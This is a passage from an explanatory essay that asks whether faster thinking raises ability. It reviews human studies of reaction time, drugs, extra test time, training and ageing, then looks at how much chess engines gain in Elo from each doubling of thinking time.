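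These results make it hard to treat inspection time as a pure measure of speed. They don't show that attention is the more basic ability, because several of the attention tests used brief displays or response deadlines, which also favour fast people. Tsukahara and colleagues adjusted for other measures of processing speed to address this, but adjustment cannot establish which ability causes which.

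If lapses of attention matter, they should show up as occasional very slow responses. Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm (2018), in *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*, describe many studies in which people's slowest responses predicted intelligence better than their fastest ones, although other studies did not find this. Der and Deary's results offer less support for the role of lapses. People whose reaction times varied more scored lower, but variability had little or no relation to test scores after adjustment for average reaction time.

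Working memory, the ability to hold and update information while using it, may also explain the correlation. Many theories treat its capacity as the main basis of reasoning. It is closely related to both attention and speed, so the explanations overlap.

Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, gives speed a more limited role. In his theory, differences between people of the same age come mainly from processing speed, which limits how complex a mental procedure they can carry out. Children's underlying speed stays the same as they get older, and they improve because they gain better control over their thinking, including the ability to suppress distracting responses. Anderson therefore argues that Alfred Binet, who helped create the first intelligence test, was mistaken in how he measured children. Binet used "mental age", the age at which an average child would get the same score, which treats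 a bright seven-year-old and an average ten-year-old with the same score as equally intelligent in the same sense.

Anderson argues that older children react faster because they get better at selecting a response. When he and his colleagues compared seven- and eleven-year-olds on two versions of a task, the older children appeared faster only on the version that made selecting a response difficult. In another study, inspection time was more closely related to children's IQ, while reaction time was more closely related to their mental age. If his theory is right, a child can gain years of mental ability with no increase in basic speed, even though speed helps explain why some children stay ahead of others. Anderson acknowledges that no task measures speed or control alone, and that the evidence doesn't rule out other theories. He also criticises most speed-based accounts for relying on the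 common-sense assumption that faster must be better, without saying which processes speed affects.

### Fast thinking or better evidence

The diffusion model makes it easier to see what a quick reaction might consist of. It describes a choice between two options as a process of gathering noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. In its basic form it has four parts:

- the drift rate, v, which is how quickly evidence builds up on average towards one option
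- the distance between the thresholds, a, which is larger in more cautious people
- the starting point, which can favour one option
- the non-decision time, which covers perception and movement.

If the process starts halfway between the thresholds and s measures the noise, then

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table uses v = 2, a = 1.5 and s = 1 as a starting point, with time in seconds. Running everything twice as fast doubles both v and s², because signal and noise both arrive at twice the rate. Better evidence doubles only v.

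| Change | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0.34 s |
| Everything runs twice as fast | 95.3% | 0.17 s |
| Twice as fast, with thresholds moved apart to use the original time | 99.6% | 0.34 s |
| Evidence twice as strong | 99.8% | 0.19 s |

A faster person becomes more accurate only by using the time saved to gather more evidence, whereas better evidence makes a person both faster and more accurate. If someone understands a problem so poorly that their thinking provides no evidence either way, the drift rate is zero and they will be right half the time at any speed.

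Drift rate depends on representation as well as speed. In *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008), the difficulty of a stimulus affects the quality of the information behind the decision. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* explains that when people decide whether they have seen an item before, drift rate reflects how well the item matches what they have stored in memory.

According to Schubert and Frischkorn, several studies have found correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence, much higher than for raw reaction times. These correlations don't isolate the effect of speed, because a higher drift rate can reflect faster processing or better evidence. Researchers usually fix the noise at a standard value when they fit the model, so someone whose whole decision process ran twice as fast would appear to have a drift rate about 1.4 times as high, with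 thresholds closer together.

Schubert and Frischkorn report that drift rate is the only parameter of the model consistently related to ability, and that more intelligent people are not faster at perception or movement. A uniformly faster brain should be faster at those too. The results fit better if intelligent people get more useful evidence from each moment of thought, though their decision processes might also run faster than the rest of their brains. They also report that drift rate explained very little of the link between the timing of brain responses and intelligence, so fast brain responses don't seem to raise ability simply by helping people gather evidence faster.

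### Higher scorers take longer on hard problems

Reaction time tests are so easy that almost anyone could get everything right with enough time. Schirner and colleagues tested people on harder problems, using 24 visual puzzles that required them to work out the rules behind a pattern. People with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the other 16.

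The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers saw more of the difficult puzzles, which alone would have raised their average time. Schirner and colleagues ruled out this explanation by comparing times on each puzzle separately. But they counted only correct answers, and some low scorers may have got hard puzzles right by guessing quickly, which would exaggerate the difference.

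The finding is consistent with intelligent people thinking quickly. The time spent on a problem is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so someone who takes each step quickly can still finish later if they take more steps. High scorers may consider more possible rules, check their answers or persist where others give up. Any of these would make their extra time useful, but the study didn't count steps. It also didn't give low scorers more time, although they were already free to take longer.

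Schirner and colleagues propose a biological explanation. They built computer models of 650 participants' brains and found that more synchronised activity made a simulated decision circuit slower but more accurate, because it gathered evidence for longer before deciding. Among the participants themselves, however, the correlation between the corresponding measure of brain connectivity and solving time was only 0.13. The models have thousands of adjustable parameters, and Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that many other mechanisms could explain the same data.

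### From a 13% difference to a tenfold speed-up

Even if speed caused the whole correlation, we could learn very little from the human data about much faster minds. In Der and Deary's youngest group, someone two standard deviations faster than average had a choice reaction time of 395 milliseconds. That is only 1.36 times the average speed, though it would be faster than about 98% of the group if the times were normally distributed. A tenfold speed-up would cut the average time to 54 milliseconds, which is nearly seven standard deviations below the average and far below the minimum of about 200 milliseconds for even the simplest reaction.

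To see what goes wrong, we can put the test scores on the usual IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15. A correlation of −0.44 then predicts that someone one standard deviation faster will score 6.6 points higher. We could extend this linearly, so that each millisecond saved adds the same number of points. Or we could assume that each equal percentage increase in speed adds the same number of points, which is how people often think about computers. In the table, both rules are set to give 6.6 points at one standard deviation.

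| Speed relative to average | Points gained if each millisecond counts equally | Points gained if each percentage increase counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 1.36 times | 13 | 14 |
| 2 times | 25 | 32 |
| 10 times | 44 | 106 |
| 10,000 times | 49 | 424 |

Among people, the two rules predict almost the same scores, so a study would need a very large sample to tell them apart. At 10 times human speed, the rules' predictions differ by 62 points. Under the first rule, a mind at that speed already gets almost all the benefit of unlimited speed, because reaction time can't fall below zero. The second rule sets no upper limit on scores, but a score hundreds of points above average has no clear meaning on a scale that only ranks people against one another.

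The predicted gain also depends on which steps speed up. By Donders's reasoning, choosing took about 249 of the 539 milliseconds, and seeing the digit and pressing a button took the rest. If only the choosing became 10 times faster, the reaction time would fall to about 315 milliseconds, and the straight-line rule would predict a gain of 21 points instead of 44.

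## What happens to ability when mental speed changes

Correlations can't settle whether speed makes people more able, but researchers can speed people up and test them again. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this with nicotine patches in *Faster, but not smarter*. Participants reacted faster on nicotine than on a placebo, but their intelligence test scores did not change significantly. Few experiments on people come as close to changing speed alone, though the nicotine probably changed other things too.

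### Faster on nicotine

Each of the 47 participants took the tests both on nicotine and on a placebo, so differences between people in education and ability didn't affect the comparison. The experiment was double-blind, meaning neither the participants nor the staff who tested them knew who was on nicotine.

To measure speed, Schubert and colleagues used a memory scanning task, in which people memorise a short list and then decide whether a given item was on it. They also recorded the timing of the P3, one of the later peaks in the brain's electrical response. The table shows the results from their conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter*. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect, and ω² estimates the share of the variance that nicotine accounts for.

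| Measure | Change on nicotine | p | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Faster | 0.026 | 0.08 |
| P3 timing | Earlier | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| Intelligence test scores | Not significant | 0.078 | 0.05 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. That seems too strong, because the estimated effect on test scores is not much smaller than the effect on reaction time, and with 47 people it is hard to tell a small effect from none.

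A rough calculation shows what such an experiment could detect. Suppose nicotine made people 3% faster. If speed caused the whole correlation that Der and Deary found among 30-year-olds, this would raise IQ by about 1.5 points. An experiment with 47 people would detect a gain that small only about a third of the time, if people's scores at two sittings correlate at 0.9. On the same assumptions, a 13% speed-up would raise IQ by 6.6 points, which the experiment would almost certainly detect. The nicotine result is therefore good evidence that a slight increase in speed doesn't produce a large gain in ability. It is weak evidence against a small gain, and very little evidence about a mind running 10 times faster.

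*Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* (2010) found that nicotine also improves some aspects of attention. Better attention should help people on intelligence tests, which makes the lack of a clear gain a little more surprising. On the other hand, Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes an experiment in which 24 non-smokers became faster on nicotine but performed worse. People can respond faster by being less careful. The earlier P3 peaks suggest that Schubert's participants did process the items faster, but they don't show that every step of reasoning sped up.

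### More effort on stimulants

Students and employees take stimulants to get more work done. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart*, tested three of them on 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Each participant took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart, in an order that varied between participants.

The participants then worked on knapsack problems, in which a person chooses among items with different weights and values to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A natural method is to take the items with the most value per kilogram first, but this can miss the best combination. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth £7, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth £5 each. The method takes the £7 item and then has no room for either of the others, which together are worth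 £10.

The problems in the experiment had 10 or 12 items, so the largest had 4,096 possible selections. The screen showed the current total weight and value, so people could concentrate on choosing. They had up to four minutes per attempt but almost always finished earlier, and they found the best solution about half the time.

The drugs made people work longer without improving their results. Participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate, and 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine, than on the placebo. They also added or removed six or seven more items before submitting an answer. When taking methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones when taking the placebo. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. In the pooled data for all three drugs, the chance of finding the best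 solution did not change significantly, and the average value of people's selections fell slightly.

Bowman and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality effort, which they measure as the average gain in value per move. This measure exaggerates the problem, because making more moves to reach a similar final value automatically lowers the average. The first full selection that people made is more convincing evidence, since extra moves could not yet affect the comparison. It had less in common with the best solution when people were on the drugs, which suggests that they started less systematically.

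Participants who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug. Chance variation between sessions could weaken the correlation between a person's results on and off a drug, but wouldn't normally reverse it. The drugs may therefore have done the most harm to people who already had a good method.

The time per move did not change significantly, so the experiment did not test faster thinking. It came closer to testing what happens when people make more moves but choose them less well. With thousands of possible selections, a few extra moves are unlikely to help much unless something guides them.

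### Extra time on reasoning tests

A simpler experiment is to give people more time without changing their brains. For a person, as for a program, having twice as long for a fixed problem is similar to working twice as fast. The match is imperfect because people tire and forget as time passes, but their knowledge and methods stay the same.

Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004), in *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores*, tested this on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They removed questions from some 30-minute sections and compared how students did on the questions that remained. The shorter sections gave students about one and a half times as long per question. The average rose from 51 seconds to 78 in a verbal section cut from 35 questions to 23, and from 72 seconds to 106 in a mathematics section cut from 25 questions to 17.

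Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and mathematics scores by less than 30. SAT scores have a standard deviation of roughly 110, so these gains would be at most about 1.4 and 4 points on a scale with the standard deviation of IQ. If speed caused all of the correlation between choice reaction time and intelligence, a person who thought one and a half times as fast should gain much more, 16 to 19 IQ points under the two rules used earlier to extend the Scottish data.

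The gap is large enough to suggest that fitting more thinking into each question isn't the main reason quick people do better, at least on an exam with moderate time pressure. However, SAT and IQ scores measure somewhat different things, and reaction time may be a poor guide to how quickly someone works through a mathematics problem. Extra time would probably matter much more on the Scottish test, which allowed only nine seconds per question. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* found that slower processing went with lower scores on timed reasoning tests, with correlations of −0.17 to −0.36, but the time limits may have made that link look stronger.

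Stronger students tended to gain more from the extra time, and students with scores of 400 or below gained nothing. Another 30 seconds can help someone finish a problem they know how to solve, but may be of little use if they don't know where to start. Even strong students must stop benefiting from extra time on short questions once they have solved the ones they can and checked their answers. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, as in chess, where players benefit from more time to think.

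### Training older people to be faster

Training might produce a more lasting increase in speed than a drug. The largest test is the ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), which began recruiting in the United States in 1998 and enrolled about 2,800 people aged 65 to 94. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in speed, reasoning or memory, or to an untrained control group. Each course had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks.

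In speed training, people looked for objects on a computer screen. As they improved, the objects appeared for shorter times, or people had to do a second task at the same time. Reasoning training taught strategies for finding the pattern in a series of letters or words, such as a, c, e, g, i, and predicting the next item.

Immediately after the course, 87% of people who had speed training had reliably improved on the speed tests, compared with 31% of the control group. The table shows improvement relative to the control group, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean better performance.

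| Training | Ability tested | Immediately | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Speed | 1.46 | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| Speed | Reasoning | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Speed | Memory | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning | Speed | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Speed training produced a very large gain in speed and essentially none in reasoning or memory. If even a tenth of the initial gain had carried over, reasoning would have improved by about 0.15 standard deviations, which the trial was probably large enough to detect. A few hours of instruction in how to look for patterns did improve reasoning, which supports the view that methods matter more than speed on this kind of problem.

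The same pattern held for years. Willis, Tennstedt and colleagues found in *Long-term Effects of Cognitive Training on Everyday Functional Outcomes in Older Adults* that the effect of speed training on speed was still 0.76 after five years, and that each kind of training had benefited the ability it targeted. Over the same period, Jones, Marsiske and colleagues found in *The ACTIVE Cognitive Training Interventions and Trajectories of Performance Among Older Adults* (2013) that reasoning training reduced age-related decline, but speed training did not. Rebok and colleagues found in *ACTIVE Ten-Year Effects on Cognition and Functioning* (2014) that people trained in speed or reasoning still did better on tests of that ability after a decade.

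These results would be strong evidence against speed as a cause of reasoning ability if the training had made people think faster in general, but it may not have. The speed tests measured how long people needed to see a display to identify and locate objects in it, and they had practised a very similar task. They may have learned where to look and how to divide their attention, rather than become faster at every mental step.

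Some evidence suggests a broader effect. *A randomized controlled trial of cognitive training*, another study of visual speed training, which 620 people completed, found small to medium gains after a year on several other tests, including matching symbols to digits and reading words aloud. But these tests also reward speed, so the gains don't show that people could solve harder problems. General brain-training programs have had trouble producing even this much transfer. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end*, 103 older adults used either a training app or an active control for three months. Those with the app improved on the tasks they practised, but not on separate tests of memory, speed, attention and language.

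Speed training seems to help some people in everyday life. Willis and colleagues found that people who received booster sessions became faster at practical tasks such as looking up a telephone number and reacting to road signs. But neither speed training nor its boosters significantly improved everyday problem-solving. Participants also reported how much difficulty they had with activities such as cooking and managing money. The estimated benefits of speed and reasoning training on this measure were similar, at 0.26 and 0.29 standard deviations, but only the effect of reasoning training was statistically significant.

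The latest follow-up, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026), used health insurance records to track dementia diagnoses in 2,021 of the participants. In the control group, 49% were diagnosed within 20 years. The rate of diagnosis was about 25% lower among people who had speed training and at least one booster (95% confidence interval 5 to 41% lower). Speed training without boosters made no difference, and neither memory nor reasoning training had a significant effect.

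This result is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. When Coe and colleagues included everyone in each training group, none of the three groups had a significantly lower rate than the control group. Only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions were eligible for boosters, and they may have been healthier or more motivated than the control group. A fairer comparison is between eligible people whom the researchers randomly chose for boosters and those they did not. Here the rate was 19% lower with boosters, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to no difference. The preregistration, a research plan published in advance, also left out the booster analysis. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight and point out that boosters were part of the trial's original design.

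Even if speed training delays dementia, that would be a different benefit from making healthy people more able. Physical exercise can also help people keep their mental abilities, without necessarily making them think faster.

### Slower with age

Ageing changes mental speed far more than nicotine does. In Der and Deary's sample, the 69-year-olds took 35% longer on the choice reaction test than the 30-year-olds. Reasoning also declines with age, and the psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed that slower processing causes much of this decline.

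*The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (Salthouse, 1996) describes two ways this could happen. Someone who takes longer over the early steps of a problem has less time for the later ones. They may also forget the early results before they can use them, as in Jensen's theory, and extra time wouldn't help with that.

*Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed* found that older people had lower fluid intelligence, but that the link disappeared after adjusting for measures of processing speed. This appears to support Salthouse, because we would expect it if ageing impaired reasoning only by slowing people down. But we would also expect it if ageing damaged speed and reasoning separately, and speed was a good measure of the damage. Adjusting for grey hair would probably weaken the link between age and reasoning too, even though grey hair doesn't impair reasoning.

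The same study gives some reason to doubt the causal explanation. Adjusting for both the timing of brain responses and non-decision time produced tentative evidence that older people reasoned better than expected. Non-decision time, which is the time spent seeing a signal and moving a finger, is unlikely to cause poor reasoning, but it could be a good sign of how much a brain has aged.

It is also unclear how much thinking itself slows with age. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020) explain in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* that older people might respond more slowly because of poorer vision, slower movements or greater caution. The diffusion model can separate these effects from the drift rate, the speed at which someone gathers evidence for a decision.

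*Mental speed is high until age 60 as revealed by analysis of over a million participants* (von Krause, Radev and Voss, 2022) applied this model to about 1.2 million people who had sorted words and pictures into categories online. Average response times began to rise at around age 20. According to the model, this was because people became more cautious and took longer over perception and movement. Drift rate began to fall substantially only after about age 60.

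A smaller study, *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, found a less favourable pattern, with drift rates rising until about age 30 and then declining steadily until about 60. But most individual tasks showed no overall correlation between age and drift rate, and older people had higher drift rates on one verbal task. A lifetime of reading may give them better evidence about words, even if each mental step takes longer.

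If von Krause and colleagues are right, slower decision-making can't explain much of the decline in reasoning between 30 and 60. But sorting words and pictures is easy, and people's speed at it may not reflect how quickly they work through a hard problem. Both studies also compared different people at different ages, who grew up with different schooling and health.

Following the same people over time can help separate the effects of ageing from lifelong differences. *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936* (Deary, Gow and colleagues, 2007) describes 1,091 people in Scotland who took the same intelligence test at ages 11 and 70, and detailed tests of mental speed in old age. Childhood ability accounts for about half of the differences in ability in old age, so a study that tests people only once can easily mistake a lifelong difference for an effect of ageing. With childhood scores, researchers can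 ask whether slow 70-year-olds have declined more than others or were always less able. But the group took no reaction time tests at age 11, so even this comparison can't show whether people slowed down before their reasoning declined. Ageing also changes memory, health and brain structure along with speed, so it never isolates the effect of speed.

### Victorian reaction times

Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. If reaction times slowed over the same period, populations became slower while getting better at intelligence tests.

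*Were the Victorians cleverer than us?* (Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Murphy, 2013) compared modern studies with measurements from the late nineteenth century, including Galton's, and estimated that simple reaction times had slowed from a little under 200 milliseconds to about 250. It argued that this slowing was a sign that underlying general intelligence had fallen by about 13 or 14 IQ points since Victorian times, even as better schooling and living conditions raised test scores.

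Critics doubt that reaction times slowed at all. The early researchers used mechanical instruments, and small differences in the signal, the button or the number of practice trials can change reaction times by tens of milliseconds. Der and Deary's 30-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds, so two modern figures can differ by 40 milliseconds without any historical change. Many of Galton's subjects were visitors who paid to have their abilities measured, and they were probably not typical of the population.

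Even if reactions did slow, that is weak evidence that intelligence fell. The inference relies on a correlation between people alive at the same time, and simple reaction time shares at most about a tenth of its variance with test scores. The rise in test scores is better established, and it shows that people can get much better at solving test problems without any known increase in basic speed. The improvement probably came from changes such as longer schooling and more practice with abstract problems. Because so much else changed over the century, we can't tell from the rise whether faster reactions would also have helped.

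### Fast animals

Some animals react and perceive faster than people without reasoning better. In many choice tasks, people's reaction time rises by about the same amount whenever the number of options doubles, a pattern called Hick's law. Some researchers had linked a smaller rise to higher intelligence. But in *Pigeon Reaction Time, Hick's Law, and Intelligence*, Vickrey and Neuringer (2000) found that pigeons' reaction times rose less than university students' did, so the size of the rise is not a good measure of intelligence across species, even if it predicts intelligence among people.

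Animals also differ in how fast they see. A flashing light looks continuous above a certain rate, called the flicker-fusion rate. This is roughly 60 flashes a second for people (depending on brightness), about 100 for pigeons, and over 200 for some flies. A fly can therefore follow movements that people see only as a blur, which helps it avoid a swatting hand. But the flicker-fusion rate mostly reflects how quickly the eye and the early stages of vision respond, so it is a poor guide to how quickly an animal could reason, if it can reason.

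Pigeons and flies are no better a guide to a fast human mind than Vinge's fast dog, because they differ from people in brain size, brain structure and almost everything they know.

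## What each doubling of thinking time buys in chess

A chess program that gets twice as long to think almost always plays better, but the improvement varies widely. Around 1980, a doubling was worth about 100 Elo points, enough to score 64% against an otherwise identical opponent. For the best programs today, it is worth perhaps 10 to 40 points, depending on the length of the game and the opening positions.

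Chess programs, usually called engines, allow a close to ideal test of speed, because an engine can play a copy of itself that has the same knowledge but half the time. Testers usually switch off learning and stop the engines from computing during the opponent's turn, so little else differs. Much of the evidence comes from hobbyists who run thousands of games on their computers and post the results on forums. The write-ups are informal, but the experiments are simple and people have repeated them with many engines.

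### Measurements from Belle to Komodo

Ken Thompson ran some of the first experiments in the late 1970s with Belle, a chess machine built at Bell Labs. He played copies of Belle that searched to different depths against each other in 20-game matches. The copy that looked four levels ahead beat the copy that looked three ahead by 16 to 4, a lead of about 240 Elo. Five levels then beat four by 14½ to 5½, or about 170 Elo. In matches this short, chance could easily shift either Elo figure by 100 points.

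Thompson then ran matches between versions of Belle searching to different depths, covering every pair from four to nine levels. He pointed out that 100 points for each doubling of speed roughly equalled 250 for each extra level, since another level took programs of that period about 5.5 times as long. The gains shrank once Belle's rating passed 2000, about the level of a strong club player. Thompson later recalled that the curve had to level off eventually, but that Belle was still on the steep part and he couldn't tell where it would flatten.

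Many later testers fixed the number of nodes, the positions an engine examines before each move. A 2013 experiment with the engine Houdini 3 covered 11 doublings, which together added 1,920 points. The table shows some of these doublings.

| Nodes per move | Elo gain |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

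A similar experiment with Stockfish 8, released in 2016, produced a curve of the same shape that flattened sooner. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at about a million nodes per move, compared with more than four million for Houdini. At the top of the range tested, a copy with 90 seconds per game was only 14 points better than a copy with 45. That match had only 100 games, so the true gain could have been zero or more than 40.

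In *Doubling of time control*, the forum user fastgm ran a more precise test with Komodo 9.3, playing 3,000 games for each doubling. In the shortest games, the side with less time had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. In the longest, the side with more time had about 43 minutes. The eight successive doublings gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. Even a constant gain per doubling would be a diminishing return, because each doubling adds as much time as the side already had. Komodo's gains also shrank with each doubling. The first 144 points took about 10 extra seconds per game, and the last 51 took more than 20 extra minutes.

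Limited memory may explain a little of this decline. Engines store positions they have already examined in a table, and fastgm kept Komodo's table at 128 megabytes throughout, so it would have filled up in the longer games. But when Stockfish's developers halved a table that was already mostly full, the engine lost about 11 points, so memory can't explain most of the decline.

### Why the gains shrink

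These figures may exaggerate the value of speed because the engines were playing themselves. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, pointed out that the deeper-searching copy finds everything its opponent finds and a little more. The 35 Elo in the title is a lower estimate from a Swedish rating list, in which engines on faster computers played a range of engines on slower ones. Nerici guessed that the gain against people would be lower still, because engines are more similar to each other than to humans.

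Self-play does seem to inflate the gains from doubling an engine's thinking time, but the gains shrink with longer thinking times against other opponents too. *Elo points gain from doubling time* provides a rough check. Komodo 5 played Houdini 3, which always had one second per move, while Komodo's time doubled from half a second to one, two and then four seconds. The doublings added 107, 93 and 81 Elo points. At similar speeds, Komodo 9.3 gained about a quarter to a third more against itself, though the versions and computers also differed. In the same discussion, the Komodo developer Larry Kaufman compared 32-bit and 64-bit versions of the engine, identical except that the 64-bit version ran almost exactly twice as fast. Against the mixed opponents on public rating lists, the faster version was about 90 points stronger at six seconds per move and 71 points stronger at a minute per move.

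Draws are a bigger problem. Suppose a fraction d of games will end in a draw whatever the stronger side does, and it wins all the others. Its score is then 1 − d/2, so its lead cannot exceed

400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

A player who wins every game that isn't drawn has a rating lead of 191 points if half the games are draws, 89 if three quarters are, and 35 if 90% are. Longer thinking times help both sides avoid losing, so more games are drawn and the rating gap shrinks. According to *NNUE at LTC*, Stockfish 11 was 253 points ahead of the engine Ethereal in games of about a minute per side, but only 170 ahead when each side had an hour.

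The measured gap between engines also depends on the starting position. In De Billoëz's forum discussion *Real engine ELO* (2026), John Kominek compared a strong group of engines with a weaker group across 324 starting arrangements of the pieces. The strong group's lead ranged from 84 to 245 points, and the standard chess position was the third worst at separating the groups. Another contributor reported that the latest engines never won ten games in a row from that position against Crafty, a much weaker and older engine.

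Stockfish's developers have run matches that help separate the effect of draws from the effect of time. They gave Stockfish 14 progressively more time against Stockfish 17, whose time stayed fixed, and played about 72,000 games for each setting. Some matches used balanced opening positions and others used positions that favored one side, with each engine playing both sides. The table shows how much each doubling of Stockfish 14's time narrowed the gap between the engines.

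| Starting time per game | Openings | Average of first two doublings | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 26 | 12 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 38 | 42 |

The third doubling was worth about half as much as the earlier ones with balanced openings, but about the same with unbalanced openings. Much of the apparent flattening at the top therefore comes from positions in which a better player has little chance to win. Some of it must have another cause, because even with unbalanced openings the gains fell by about a third when the games were six times as long.

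Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so two engines near the ceiling of perfect play would draw nearly every game. *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022) reports results close to this. Stockfish 15 lost only two of 932 games against 15 other strong engines, and an estimated 94% of games between equally matched engines in that group were draws.

If engines level off because they are near the ceiling, weaker engines should keep gaining at thinking times where stronger ones level off. In 2021, *time odds matches* tested this by having 11 engines play against themselves at one to 16 seconds per move. The table shows the gain from each doubling for five of them and the share of draws in the longest match.

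| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s | Draws at 8 v 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 53% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |

Fruit gained more than 100 points from every doubling, while Stockfish 14 gained 15 to 38 over the same range. This is good evidence that the low gains at the top depend more on how well the engine already plays than on how much time it has. Something besides rating also matters, because Stockfish 11 gained at least twice as much as Stockfish 14 at every step, although their ratings differ by only about 200 points. Stockfish 14 evaluates positions with a neural network, so it may already find many of the moves that Stockfish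 11 needs extra time to find.

Draws and the ceiling don't readily explain all of the diminishing returns. *Elo points gain from doubling time* includes an experiment in which Houdini 2 played itself at different search depths, with about 2,000 games per match. Searching six levels deep instead of five was worth 180 Elo points, but searching 17 instead of 16 was worth only 87. In that last match 57% of games were draws, so the deeper search could have led by as much as 160 points if it had won all the others. A likely explanation is that an engine's choice of move changes less often as it searches deeper, because shallower searches have already found most of the moves that matter.

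Kai Laskos, who ran the Komodo 5 experiment, extended these curves to estimate the rating of a perfect player, but withdrew such general estimates in 2020. In his experiment, each doubling was worth about 0.87 times the one before. If that continued forever, the gains after one second per move would add up to 107/(1 − 0.87), or about 820 points, which implied a limit of roughly 4000. He withdrew the estimates in a later part of *Doubling of time control* because the results depend on the openings, the opponents and how the rating model treats draws. He added that an engine with perfect knowledge of chess might even have a lower rating than some imperfect ones. If every move in a position leads to a draw with best play, perfect knowledge gives the engine no basis for choosing the one that sets a trap.

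Kominek's experiments show that such ratings can be misleading. He had several versions of Stockfish play themselves with up to 537 million nodes per move. Versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. Yet he had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 at equal nodes. The older versions got higher ratings because they kept beating slower copies of themselves, and Kominek called the result a "phony-rating".

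### Whether the best engines still gain

Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that top chess engines now gain "almost 0 elo points" from doubling their speed, compared with about 70 in the past. Another forum member replied that if this were strictly true, repeatedly halving an engine's time would never weaken it.

Recent results show a gain slightly above zero. In very fast games in March 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated 3814 on one processor core, 3826 on two and 3836 on four, with a margin of error of about two points. Each doubling of cores roughly doubled the number of positions it examined per second. Its only opponents were Stockfish 18 on other settings and Reckless, an engine of similar strength, and about nine games in ten were draws. By the formula above, an engine that drew 90% of its games and won the rest would lead by only 35 points,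 so a gain of 10 or 12 points is small on the Elo scale but a meaningful share of what was available.

Blass's claim fits these conditions fairly well, but it fails when the engines have much less time or the openings leave more room to win. Stockfish 14 gained about 40 points per doubling in the longer games with unbalanced openings. In games of about five seconds per side, Stockfish 15 gained 25 points from 20% more time, or roughly 90 per doubling, and Stockfish 7 gained the equivalent of about 145 per doubling. In another Stockfish experiment, *I try to see how many nodes do engines need to get* (2021), the engine with 50,000 nodes per move beat a copy with 5,000 by 39½ to ½, but games between copies with 50 million and 5 million were usually drawn.

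Extra time also helps Lc0, an engine that uses a large neural network to choose which lines to explore and examines far fewer positions than Stockfish. In mmt's *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11* (2020), a copy of Lc0 with twice as much time as another copy won 30 games, lost two and drew 168, a lead of 49 Elo points.

A flat curve can mean that a player has already found nearly everything, or that the problem is too far out of reach for extra speed to help. As an example of the second case, Blass imagined a game in which the players make 20 chess moves and the winner depends on whether the number of possible continuations 50 levels deep is odd or even. If it takes 24 hours to count them, an engine with two hours would do no better than one with one hour, because both would be guessing.

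### Eight times the time or eight threads

More processor cores also let an engine examine more positions, by running several threads, or separate lines of work, at the same time. Stockfish's developers compared eight threads with eight times the thinking time, testing each against an opponent with one thread and about a minute per game.

| Advantage | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
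| 8 times the time | 561 | 434 | 5 | 218 ± 16 |
| 8 threads | 476 | 521 | 3 | 179 ± 14 |

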